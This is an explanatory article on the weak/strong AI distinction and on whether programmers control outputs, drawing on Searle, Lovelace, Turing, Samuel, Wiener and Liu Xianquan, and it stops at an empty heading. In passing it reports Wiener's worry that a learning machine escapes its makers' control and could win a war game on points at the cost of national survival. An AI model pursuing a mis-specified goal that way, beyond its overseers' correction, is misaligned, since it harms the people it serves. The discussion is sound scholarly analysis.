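# Weak and strong AI, and whether a system's output is controlled by its programmer

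## What weak AI, strong AI and programmer control mean

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in 1980 to distinguish two views of how computer programs relate to minds. Other writers have since used the terms for other distinctions. Some, especially lawyers, sort systems by control. Under this control criterion, a system is weak, or a mere tool, as long as its programmer controls its output, and strong once the programmer does not. The criterion is easy to apply to a cash machine but much harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody wrote the rules by which a chatbot picks its words, and because "control" can mean at least five different things.

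### Searle's definitions

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished two views of programs that simulate human mental abilities. Weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, is the view that the computer is a very powerful tool for studying the mind. A psychologist with a theory of memory can write it as a program and test it more rigorously. Supporters of strong AI hold that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", which literally understands things and has other cognitive states. They also hold that the program is itself an explanation of human cognition, while supporters of weak AI see it only as a way to test explanations.

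Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer "no". The program, which contained a representation of what people know about restaurants, printed the same sort of answer. Someone who accepts only weak AI can find the program useful for testing a theory of how people follow stories. A supporter of strong AI thinks that the machine understood the story and that its program explains how people understand stories.

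The machine and its answers are the same in both cases, so weak and strong AI, as Searle defined them, are claims about minds. Strictly, one can ask whether strong AI is true, but not whether a given chatbot "is" weak or strong in his sense. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he rejected strong AI, using the thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. Neither definition refers to control of the output, so the dispute over whether the program written by Schank's team understood the stories doesn't depend on how many of its answers they could have foreseen.

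Later textbooks loosened the wording a little. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define weak AI as the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI as the hypothesis that machines that do so are actually thinking. Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, describes weak AI as the idea that AI merely simulates mental states. This claims slightly more than Searle's weak AI, since a person can think computers are useful to psychology without having an opinion on whether any of them has a mind. Both versions are still about minds. Russell and Norvig add that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one, which may partly explain why the terms were available for other uses.

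### Two later uses: range and control

One of those uses was to describe range of ability. In August 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *Forbes* that "strong" AI is machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, while "narrow" AI equals or exceeds people at specific tasks such as routing e-mail or landing aeroplanes. Treder (2005) quotes both definitions in *Advanced Human Intelligence*. Range is a matter of degree, and it can increase without anyone settling whether the system has a mind. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred the term "artificial general intelligence" to avoid confusion between Kurzweil's idea and Searle's, as Proulx (2007) notes in a summary.

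Some writers still use "weak" and "strong" in the older way, to describe the range of tasks a system can perform. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) uses "weak AI" for systems narrower than human intelligence, such as chess computers and route planners, and "strong AI" for more flexible ones. He counts chatbots that can write on many subjects as a sign that strong AI is becoming a reality. Searle would have agreed that such chatbots exist but denied that they brought strong AI any closer to being true. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a page from an Aalto University online course, separates the question of how many tasks a system can perform from the question of whether it has mental states. "Narrow" and "general" are clearer terms for the range of tasks.

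*An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for helping benefit-risk assessment* (2021) distinguishes weak from strong AI by how far a system depends on its programming. Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues wanted categories that regulators and engineers could share. In their account, weak AI depends on people to program its targets and functions and to enter every possible scenario by hand beforehand. Strong AI can go beyond what people programmed into it and find new strategies or solutions. They class Siri, Alexa and the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s as weak, and wrote that no proper example of strong AI yet existed.

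Chassang and colleagues also describe weak AI as narrow and strong AI as close to general human intelligence, and they connect the difference with whether people supervise the learning. These features need not occur together. A program that learns to spot tumours from scans that doctors have labelled is narrow and learns under supervision, yet nobody entered its scenarios by hand. Chassang and colleagues say that people programmed "all rules and moves" into IBM's chess machine, but no one could have listed the right move for every position. The programmers wrote rules for searching and for scoring positions, and the program used them to work out the moves.

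The core idea is clear enough without these additions, and scholars of criminal law have used it. Ye's (叶) *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?") describes a debate among Chinese scholars over harmful acts that an AI system carries out independently, outside the scope of the program people designed for it. One participant, Liu Xianquan (劉), divides the technology's development into ordinary robots in the past, weak AI in the present and strong AI in the future in *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*.

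The word "tool" probably makes it easier to confuse Searle's use of "weak AI" with the lawyers'. For Searle, the computer is a tool for psychologists. Under the control criterion, a weak system is a tool in the sense that it carries out the purposes of whoever is behind it. Searle does say that our tools are extensions of our purposes, but he says it to explain why people talk as if a thermostat "perceives" the temperature or an automatic door "knows" when to open. He doesn't use it to distinguish weak from strong AI.

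### How a hand-written program produces output

Whether a programmer controls a system's output depends on how the output comes about. The simplest case is a program in which a person wrote out every step. Müller describes an algorithm as a mechanical, step-by-step procedure that leads to a result once carried out completely. Here is one for a cash machine checking a customer's code:

1. Read the number on the card.
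2. Ask the customer for a four-digit code.
3. If the code matches the bank's record for that card, show the menu.
4. If it does not match, show "Wrong code" and add one to the count of failed attempts.
5. If the count has reached three, keep the card. Otherwise return to step 2.

Real cash machines do more than this, such as encrypting the code, but they work in the same way. For everything that appears on the screen, a person wrote the line of the program that put it there.

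### How a trained language model produces output

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate routine picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the longer text.

The probabilities come from a network of simple arithmetical operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Programmers write the code for the network, but they do not choose the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights. A large model has billions of weights, and they start out random. A training program runs the network on the beginning of a passage of text and compares the resulting probabilities with the token that really came next. It then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more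 probable, and repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually add further rounds of training to shift the weights towards producing the kinds of answer they want. People choose the network's design, the training text and the kinds of answer to favour, but they do not set the weights one by one and would not know what values to give them.

Joshua Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told VentureBeat that inside the model there is "just a bunch of numbers". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that people do not program such models directly, and that the strategies the models develop in training are at first inscrutable to their developers. For example, nobody gave Anthropic's model Claude a procedure for adding numbers, yet it could add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. When the researchers traced the calculation,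 they found a method different from the one schools teach: one path computed a rough size for the answer, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95.

People do write the code that picks the token by hand. HexaHype's *Sampling and decoding*, a lesson in an online course on language models, stresses that the choice happens outside the network. In the lesson's table, "mat" has a probability of 0.32, "floor" 0.11 and "roof" 0.07, with the rest spread over the remaining vocabulary. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the code considers only these three words, dividing each probability by their total of 0.50 gives 64% for "mat", 22% for "floor" and 14% for "roof".

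With sampling switched on, the routine draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.64 gives "mat", one from 0.64 up to 0.86 gives "floor", and anything higher gives "roof". A hundred runs should give about 64 mats, 22 floors and 14 roofs. The random number normally comes from a formula that starts from a stored value, the seed, so a second run with the same seed gives the same number and the same word.

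Programmers can also adjust how adventurous the draw is, with a setting known as temperature. Machine Learning Mastery gives the rule as **p** = softmax(**z**/T), where **z** stands for the network's raw scores, T for the temperature, and softmax for a function that turns scores into probabilities adding up to one. If one already has the probabilities at temperature 1, the rule amounts to raising each of them to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they again add up to one. For the three words the results are:

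| Setting | mat | floor | roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 48.7% | 28.5% | 22.8% |
| Temperature 1 | 64.0% | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 85.8% | 10.1% | 4.1% |
| Sampling off | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With sampling off, the routine always picks the most probable word. It then completes the sentence about the cat with "mat" every time, although small numerical differences between computers can occasionally change the choice when two words are almost equally probable. The programmer still has not written a rule about cats and mats. "Mat" is the most probable word because of weights produced by training, and anyone who wants to know which word the routine will pick has to run the network.

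### Five senses of control

A person who says that a programmer controls a system's output may have any of the following in mind.

- Specification: a person wrote the rules that produce the output.
- Determination: the program, its stored values, the input and any random seed together fix the output.
- Prediction: someone can say what the output will be without running the system.
- Explanation: someone can say, after the fact, how the system came to produce the output.
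- Steering: the maker can shape the system's general behaviour and correct it when it goes wrong.

The cash machine has all five. Say the bank's record for a card is 4417 and the customer types 4471. A programmer wrote the line that refuses the code, which is specification. The same code, record and count of failures will always lead to the same refusal, which is determination. Anyone who has read the five steps can predict the refusal with pencil and paper. If the customer complains, a technician can explain the refusal by pointing to step 4 and to the log of what the customer typed. And if the bank decides three attempts are too few, a programmer can change the three in step 5 to a five without affecting anything else.

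In a program this short, the person who wrote the rules can also read them, work through them and change them. It is therefore natural to call all of this "control", and someone whose idea of a computer comes from programs like this one has little reason to distinguish between these abilities.

A programmer can specify every rule in a hand-written program and still be unable to predict its output. Aalto University gives a set of rules for playing noughts and crosses without ever losing, the last of which is to play in any free corner or, if there is none, on a side square. If the programmer lets a random number decide which corner, she cannot predict the move, though the seed determines it. Even without randomness, the programmers of a chess program may be unable to predict its next move because there is too much to work out. If they could predict its moves, a program that plays better than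 they do would be of little use to them.

Trained models give further cases where one sense of control is present without another. With sampling off, the output in the three-word example is determined but not specified. An output can also be predictable without being specified. Most people would correctly predict what a current chatbot will answer if asked for the capital of France, though no one wrote a rule containing the answer. Developers can also steer outputs without specifying them, for example by training a model to refuse requests for dangerous information without writing the wording of any particular refusal. Experiments are needed to find out how much determination, prediction, explanation and steering the makers of large models have, and the answer may differ from one kind of output to another.

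It is also less obvious who "the programmer" of a trained model is. Hundreds of people may have worked on the code, the data and the later rounds of training, and the user's request also has a large influence on the output. A cash machine responds to its customer too, but only in ways that someone specified in advance.

### What people want the criterion for

People use the control criterion mainly because they hope it will settle questions beyond whether a machine is weak or strong AI. These questions do not all depend on the same sense of control.

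One question is who originated an output. If a program prints a joke that nobody at the company had thought of, it may be unclear whether the machine came up with it or only carried out what its makers had put in. Specification matters most here, since a person who wrote the rules has at least some claim to whatever follows from them, even if the joke surprised her. Authorship is a related question with financial consequences, because a person who asks a program for a picture may want to sell the result and stop others from copying it. The control at issue may then be the user's, and the programmer's may matter little.

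Blame depends more on whether anyone could predict and steer the system. People usually hold someone responsible for a harm that the person could have foreseen and prevented, even if nobody wrote the rule that caused it. If the makers could do neither, it may seem that no one is left to blame. Ye describes a Chinese debate about whether the machine itself could then be blamed. Ye argues that it could not, because AI cannot have consciousness, free will or human emotional motives, so this part of the argument does depend on minds.

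An agent is something that acts on goals of its own. List connects agency with responsibility, since people often treat free will as a condition of being responsible for anything. But he is interested in a system's control over its own actions, and he denies that unpredictability is the test for it. Proving that a programmer doesn't control an output is therefore not enough to prove that the system is an agent. The maker of a pair of dice cannot predict or correct a throw, yet the dice are not agents. Someone who calls a system an agent also has to show that something in the system, such as its own goals, controls what it does.

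## The view that the output is always the programmer's

Some people hold that a computer's output always comes from the people who programmed it, however much it surprises them. If they are right, no machine could ever count as strong under the control criterion. The argument has four steps:

1. People supply the rules that a computer follows.
2. Those rules, together with the input, fix the output.
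3. The computer therefore adds nothing of its own.
4. Whatever it produces therefore originates with the people who supplied the rules.

The argument starts from specification and determination, so it doesn't matter whether the programmer could predict the output or explain it afterwards.

### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave this view its best-known wording in 1843, in notes she added to her translation of an article by L. F. Menabrea. The article described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. At the start of Note G of *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace wrote, "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." She thought it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate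 any new truth, and its job was to help people use what they already knew.

She meant this as a warning against exaggeration, and she didn't have a low opinion of the machine. She wrote that people tend to overrate a new thing and then underrate it once they find they were wrong. In Note A she suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music of any length, if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could work on.

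Punched cards were to control the engine, as they controlled the patterns woven by a Jacquard loom. In Note F, Lovelace considered eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations. She counted 330 repetitions of the same group of operations (multiply, multiply, subtract). Three cards would be enough, because the engine could reuse them. The person who prepares the cards specifies the whole calculation without doing any of it.

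Lovelace expected the engine to produce results that nobody knew beforehand. She thought this might be its greatest value, since some calculations were too long for people to do reliably. Astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the moon's motion, and for fourteen of them they disagreed even on whether the number was positive or negative. She also pointed out that people could make up arbitrary formulas and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.

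Mistakes in the output would also be human ones. Lovelace conceded that the cards could contain wrong instructions even if the mechanism never failed. She also thought the engine might advance science indirectly, but she credited this to people, who would come to see their subject differently as they rewrote it for the machine.

By her wording, the engine can do whatever people know how to order it to do. Its limits therefore depend on what people know, and they might find out how to order a machine to learn.

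### Turing's replies

In a 1950 article on whether machines can think, the British mathematician Alan Turing gave several replies to "Lady Lovelace's objection," some better than others.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written that Lovelace's remark does not rule out a later machine that learns. Lovelace had described the Analytical Engine on the evidence she had, which gave her no reason to think it could originate anything. Turing added that the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could mimic any other digital machine. If some digital machine can think for itself, then in a sense the engine could have done so too.

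Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he calculated carelessly. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result. He expected critics to say that the creative act lay in his own mind and did the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine. That is probably true, but it doesn't help him much, because a book can surprise its reader even though everything in it originated with its author.

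In a further reply, Turing said that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were so, there would be no merit in working them out. Elsewhere in the article, he described a program he had put on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the next one.

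This is a good argument against the view that control requires an observer to be able to predict the output. It has less force against Lovelace, who had already said that people could order a calculation without knowing the result. Turing had also written the Manchester program himself, so its replies followed from his rules even though no observer could predict them.

Turing's reply about learning machines is stronger. He proposed to write a program that simulated a child's mind, with little in it at first, and to educate it, partly with reward and punishment signals. The teacher, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, programmers aim to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this difference, Turing thought it strange to keep saying that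 a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

A follower of Lovelace can answer that people ordered the machine to learn. Turing presented the difficulty as a paradox, asking how a machine's rules can change if they describe how it will react to everything that ever happens to it. He replied that those rules never change, and that learning changes more modest rules that hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. People plainly supply the permanent rules, but it is much less clear that they supply the temporary ones.

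### Surprise and origination

In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021), Sylvie Delacroix, then at the University of Birmingham, argues that Turing missed Lovelace's point when he replaced "originate" with "surprise". She argues that something can surprise people without any pretension to originate anything, and that such a pretension doesn't guarantee surprise. An earthquake can surprise a city though no one originated it, and a poet can write something original that her friends expected.

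Delacroix also distinguishes between kinds of surprise. Some, such as Turing's surprise after forgetting his assumption about the voltage, are trivial because they result only from our limited ability to store and process data. Others make us question how we understand ourselves or our surroundings, and only some of these come from someone trying to be original. She argues that a machine would need a kind of autonomy far beyond the operational autonomy of learning machines to produce surprises of that last kind. She would therefore reverse Turing's question and ask whether we can surprise computers.

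In an earlier version of the argument, *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*, Delacroix (2017) wrote that digital machinery still lacked the necessary skill at interpretation, but that a machine that acquired it might eventually originate something. Today's chatbots interpret language far better than the systems she had in mind. It is harder to say whether any of them can be surprised in her sense, since a chatbot can report surprise without having revised its understanding of anything.

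Her objection seems to defeat the reply that appeals to surprise, but it doesn't affect Turing's point about teachers. That point is about who knew how to order the behaviour, so it would hold even if the pupil never surprised anyone.

### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Turing's learning machine was mostly a proposal, although he had tried teaching a simple one. By the end of the 1950s Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had a learning program that beat him at checkers (draughts). *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. It started with the rules of the game, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. Samuel did not specify how much each feature mattered, or whether the feature was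 good or bad.

The program looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored the positions it reached. It assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine, and it chose the move with the best score on that assumption. To score a position, it took the difference between the two sides on each feature, such as how freely a side could move, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results. Samuel had 38 such features, with 16 in use at any one time and 22 in reserve, plus a separate term for being ahead in pieces.

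To adjust the weights, the program at each turn compared the score it had given the board at its previous turn with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the later score was lower, the program had probably given too much weight to features that counted in its favour and too little to those that counted against it. If the later score was higher, the correction went the other way.

A simplified example has two features, mobility and control of the centre. The weights start at 2 and 1, neither side is ahead in pieces, and the program must choose between two moves.

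| Move | Mobility | Centre | Score with weights 2 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | −1 | +4 | 2 | 7 |

The program chooses A, since 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. At its next turn it looks ahead and finds that it will have no advantage in mobility and be three points behind in the centre, which gives a score of −3, a drop of 8. Mobility had raised the earlier score and the centre had lowered it, so the program reduces the weight on mobility to 1 and raises the weight on the centre to 2. If the same choice comes up again, it will choose B.

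The real program used a more cautious method. For each feature, it kept a record of how well the feature's sign had agreed with the sign of the change, and it set the weights from these records. It moved features that repeatedly did badly to the bottom of the reserve list and brought in others. When it played against itself, one copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case the learning had got stuck.

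In the first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Two of them later regained the largest weight with their signs reversed, so the program now counted as bad what it had earlier counted as good. By the end, the program was a better-than-average player, but it still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Samuel did set a fixed sign for the term for being ahead in pieces. If he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to get rid of his pieces, and practice would have made it better at giving them away. He described this term as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

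### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), thought programs like Samuel's refuted the view that goes back to Lovelace. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it", along with the conclusion people often drew from it, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could step in or change its policy at any time.

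His main example was the checkers program. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them, and so they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He admitted that the list of factors they could use might be rigid, but people who had played against them found originality in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

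Wiener also argued that even if people can in principle understand any machine they build, they may not do so until long after it has finished its task. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory is programmed to produce as many bottles as possible. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also worried that the military would use war games to train machines that decide when to launch weapons. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

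Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He denied that a machine has a will and said that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has been put in comes out. He argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer also specified.

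In the small example above, the program comes to favour the centre, though the programmer never decided that it should. He decided that it should try to win, and wrote a procedure that gave more weight to whatever correlated with doing well. Samuel would call the preference for the centre a subsidiary intention and attribute it to the programmer. If the programmer had reversed the sign on the term for pieces, the program would have developed quite different preferences, which suggests that its aim came from him.

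Much of what Wiener wrote is compatible with this view. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked for, so Samuel could accept the story and blame the owner for a bad instruction. Wiener's complaint is that the owner can't correct the instruction in time. The owner would then be the source of the output but lack control in the sense of being able to steer it. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", which is a human failing.

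Wiener and Samuel disagreed about the weights, though neither needed to dispute how the program worked. Wiener called the weights original because Samuel hadn't chosen them, and Samuel called them his own because his rules had produced them.

Samuel didn't change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments for a mathematician who had sent him material on Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern about automation almost paranoid, and said that people who shared it were blaming the computer for man's failings.

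### Samuel's dilemma

Samuel ended the passage by writing that anyone who disagrees with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

Wiener didn't think that the checkers program departed from its instructions, so the charge of magic is unfair to him. One can accept that the program followed every instruction and still deny that the resulting move was Samuel's, for example because the opponents' play, a cause outside the program, had helped to set the weights.

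If a machine originates nothing because its output follows from rules and input, the same may be true of people, which is a weakness in the argument. Turing had already asked who could be certain that their own original work wasn't just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. According to Burck's 1964 *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. In their view, genes program us at birth, and after that our abilities depend on how we take in and use what life gives us.

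Samuel assumed that this would make the will an illusion. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think a person can act freely even if earlier causes determine what she does. A compatibilist can agree with Newell and Simon that people are mechanical in this sense and still believe that people have a will, so Samuel's dilemma leaves out at least one option. Compatibilism also means that someone who denies that the checkers program had a will needs a better reason than that it followed rules, though it doesn't show that the program had a will.

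Samuel could have answered that a program has an author with purposes, whereas genes and upbringing mostly don't. Philosophers of free will test whether this difference matters by imagining people whom someone else has designed to act in a certain way. But this answer is separate from the argument about rules and outputs, which would apply equally to a person.

Burck also reported that Samuel admitted an exception, which was that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. Samuel thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. He expected programs to modify their own rules, and even the way they modified them, but only after people had shown them how. He also thought that people teaching a machine to be intelligent would need a higher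 order of intelligence than the machine would have.

That last prediction has not held up well. Developers have built large language models by training networks whose strategies they did not understand beforehand, and AI systems have now proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. The approach behind these systems resembles one that Samuel set aside in 1959 as less efficient, in which a randomly connected network learns through reward and punishment, though he said it should lead to general-purpose learning machines. Still, the output could be the programmers' even if they need to understand less than predicted.

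### Johnson, Miller and Hew

Later writers have defended conclusions like Samuel's with less emphasis on what machines can do. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems cannot be moral agents because they lack the intentions to act that arise from an agent's freedom. But she distinguished them from rocks and rivers, because people make and deploy computer systems for purposes that are built into how the systems behave. She held that when someone acts using a computer, we should evaluate the designer, the system and the user together.

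Her version avoids a weakness in the four-step argument because it doesn't attribute the whole output to the programmer. It also relies explicitly on a claim about freedom, whereas Samuel tried to draw his conclusion from how programs work.

In *Un-making Artificial Moral Agents* (2008), Johnson and Keith Miller responded to an argument by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. Floridi and Sanders had argued that a computer can count as a moral agent if one describes it at a suitable level of abstraction, roughly by looking at how it interacts and adapts and ignoring how it works inside. Johnson and Miller objected that the choice of description doesn't settle whether a computer is a moral agent, and that some descriptions hide the people who make and run the system. They wanted descriptions of computers to make the connection to those people clear. This is useful for finding out who should answer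 for a harm. But it is partly a recommendation about how to talk, and one could follow it while believing that no programmer originated the particular output.

Patrick Hew argued in *Artificial Moral Agents Are Infeasible with Foreseeable Technologies* (2014) that an artificial agent deserves moral praise only if people outside it did not supply all of its rules of behaviour and its mechanisms for getting new rules. He thought that foreseeable technology would not meet this condition, so people would keep all responsibility for what the machine does.

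Hew's condition is useful because it deals with learning directly. Showing that nobody wrote the checkers program's weights isn't enough to meet it, since Samuel wrote the procedure that produced them. The same reply can be made about a language model, whose developers wrote the training program. Even a system that rewrote its own learning procedure might fail the test if people had supplied the procedure it used to do so.

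One may question whether anything could meet Hew's condition. People don't choose their genes or their first teachers, and whatever they later use to revise their habits developed out of these. The condition exempts people only because other people did not design all their equipment. Like the answer suggested for Samuel, it therefore assumes that it matters whether a machine was designed by someone with purposes.

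### When data and opponents shape the output

The argument that the output belongs to the people who supplied the rules overlooks the input, even though its own premise is that rules and input together determine the output. This mattered little in Lovelace's case, because the people who prepared the cards could also choose the numbers for the engine to work on. It matters more when the input changes how the machine behaves later.

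In his first series of tests, for example, Samuel found that bad play by an opponent often caused his program to adjust its weights wrongly. When the opponent blundered, the program's position improved, and it credited features that hadn't caused the improvement. Samuel changed the procedure so that it adjusted the weights less drastically after an improvement. The opponents had been helping to set the weights in a direction he didn't want.

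If one copy of Samuel's program plays a club champion for a month and an identical copy plays beginners, the two may end up with different weights and choose different moves in the same position. Samuel wrote the same rules for both, so explaining why their moves differ requires mentioning their opponents as well as his rules.

He could reply that he had decided to let opponents have this influence. That makes him responsible for setting up the procedure, and perhaps for its foreseeable results, but it doesn't make him the author of each result. Similarly, the maker of a kaleidoscope chooses the mirrors and beads and intends people to turn it, but she doesn't compose the patterns they see. The person turning it doesn't compose them either, and it would be odd to say that the kaleidoscope does. Some outputs may have no single originator, so showing that an output isn't the machine's doesn't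 prove that it is the programmer's.

Samuel had a stronger claim to his program's play than a modern developer would have to a language model's output, because he also supplied the ideas the program used. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he reported that the list of features the program weighed was still "man-generated" and that he had made no progress in getting the machine to produce new ones. In a draft epilogue to the work, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he wrote that the program had started with the rules and some limited expert knowledge, which had passed through him. It then had to infer the weights from games against people or from records of expert play. A language model gets no such list from its developers and forms its own features during training, as Claude did with its method of adding numbers.

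Someone might revise the argument by replacing "the programmer" with "people". People wrote the text a language model learns from, and other people judge its answers in later training, so perhaps everything in the output is human in origin even if no one person put it there. This is more plausible, but the output is then no longer the programmer's in particular. The revised argument also fits self-play badly, because when Alpha played Beta, no person chose the moves Alpha learned from. The only human contribution was the program both copies ran.

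Programmers do have a strong claim to control a program's general aim. Samuel's program played to win at ordinary checkers because he had programmed it to, and no opponent could have trained it to aim for a win at give-away checkers instead. If setting the aim is enough for control, the control criterion classes every computer program as weak AI, including one that nobody can predict, explain or stop. A court would then need another sense of control to distinguish a cash machine from a chatbot.

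## The view that strong AI begins where the program's control ends

In the 2019 theory of Liu Xianquan, a criminal lawyer at the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, strong AI begins when a robot can decide and act under its own consciousness and will, beyond what its human-made program controls. Liu treats cash machines and conversational systems as different stages of one development, but he counts neither as strong AI.

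He describes the history of robots as the growth of discernment and control. Discernment is the ability to recognise what an act is and what it will lead to, and control is the ability to carry it out or refrain. As a robot gains these abilities, human will and consciousness play a smaller part in what it does, which he calls a trade-off between people and machines. He takes free will to be the core of criminal responsibility, so he thinks that if the will behind an act shifts from a person to a robot, responsibility has to shift too.

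### Liu Xianquan's three stages

The first stage, "yesterday", covers ordinary robots such as cash machines and factory arms, which don't learn. Liu Xianquan argues that a cash machine is neither a mere machine nor a person. Its program lets it check a customer's code, which he regards as a function of the human brain, but it has no other such functions. He puts the "human" element in such robots at 10 to 30 per cent. If someone commits a crime with one, only the user is liable, just as the maker of a kitchen knife is not liable for a stabbing.

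He places "today" in the stage of weak AI. He includes everything based on deep learning (training many-layered networks on data) in this stage, so he doesn't treat learning as the start of strong AI. His examples are shopping recommendations, Go programs, driverless cars and conversation between people and machines. He still regards a weak robot as a human tool because it acts only on its designer's program or its user's instructions.

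He applies this even to Norman, a system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained in 2018 on images and text about death. Norman then gave morbid descriptions of the images it was shown. He writes that Norman had no will of its own, because its descriptions still depended on the researchers' data and program.

He estimates the human element in weak AI at 50 to 70 per cent, and adds that some systems already outdo people in their field. In a 2017 contest, for example, a medical imaging system recognised rectal cancer slightly more accurately than hospital doctors, and much faster.

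At this stage developers and users share the liability, depending on what each knew and intended:

- If a developer builds a robot that can only commit crimes, and the user knows this, both are guilty of an intentional crime. A user who mistakes it for a lawful tool is negligent at most.
- If a developer carelessly leaves a flaw in a lawful robot and a user deliberately exploits it, the user is liable for the intentional crime and the developer for negligence.
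- If the harm comes from the limits of the technology, or from causes that were hard to foresee, neither is liable. He treats it as an accident.

If a driverless car breaks traffic rules and causes an accident, its designer would normally be responsible, provided the law had given designers a duty to prevent such violations. The passengers did nothing to cause the accident. Even if the car's program went wrong, he writes, one can trace the failure to a mistake in designing or writing it.

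"Tomorrow" brings strong AI, with a human element of 90 per cent or more. A strong robot would answer for its own crimes, or share liability with its developer or user if they acted together. Existing Chinese penalties would not suit it, so he proposes new ones. For a robot without a body there are three:

1. Deleting data that it needs to commit the crime, which he compares to cutting off a murderer's hands.
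2. Altering its program to limit its learning and its access to data, so that it can act only within human control.
3. Deleting the program altogether, as a form of death penalty.

A robot with a body could also lose some or all of its freedom of movement while people retaught it ethics and law. If that failed, they could destroy it. Courts could also fine robots if the law ever let them own property.

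He expects the objection that an entity nobody can punish cannot be a criminal. He answers that legislators should first decide what is a crime and then find a penalty. China's 1979 criminal code did not cover crimes by organisations, partly because nobody can imprison or execute an organisation. The 1997 code made organisations liable and let courts fine them.

In *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The development of generative AI and the emergence of capacity for criminal responsibility"), Liu Xianquan (2024) applied the theory to ChatGPT. He still classed it as weak AI, but argued that such systems could someday have a will of their own even without a brain or life. Borrowing terms from Immanuel Kant, he suggested that they may, like people, be subject both to natural laws and to moral laws that a free being gives itself. One could then presume that they may have free will, which he considers the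 most essential condition of criminal responsibility.

### Problems with the percentages and the trade-off

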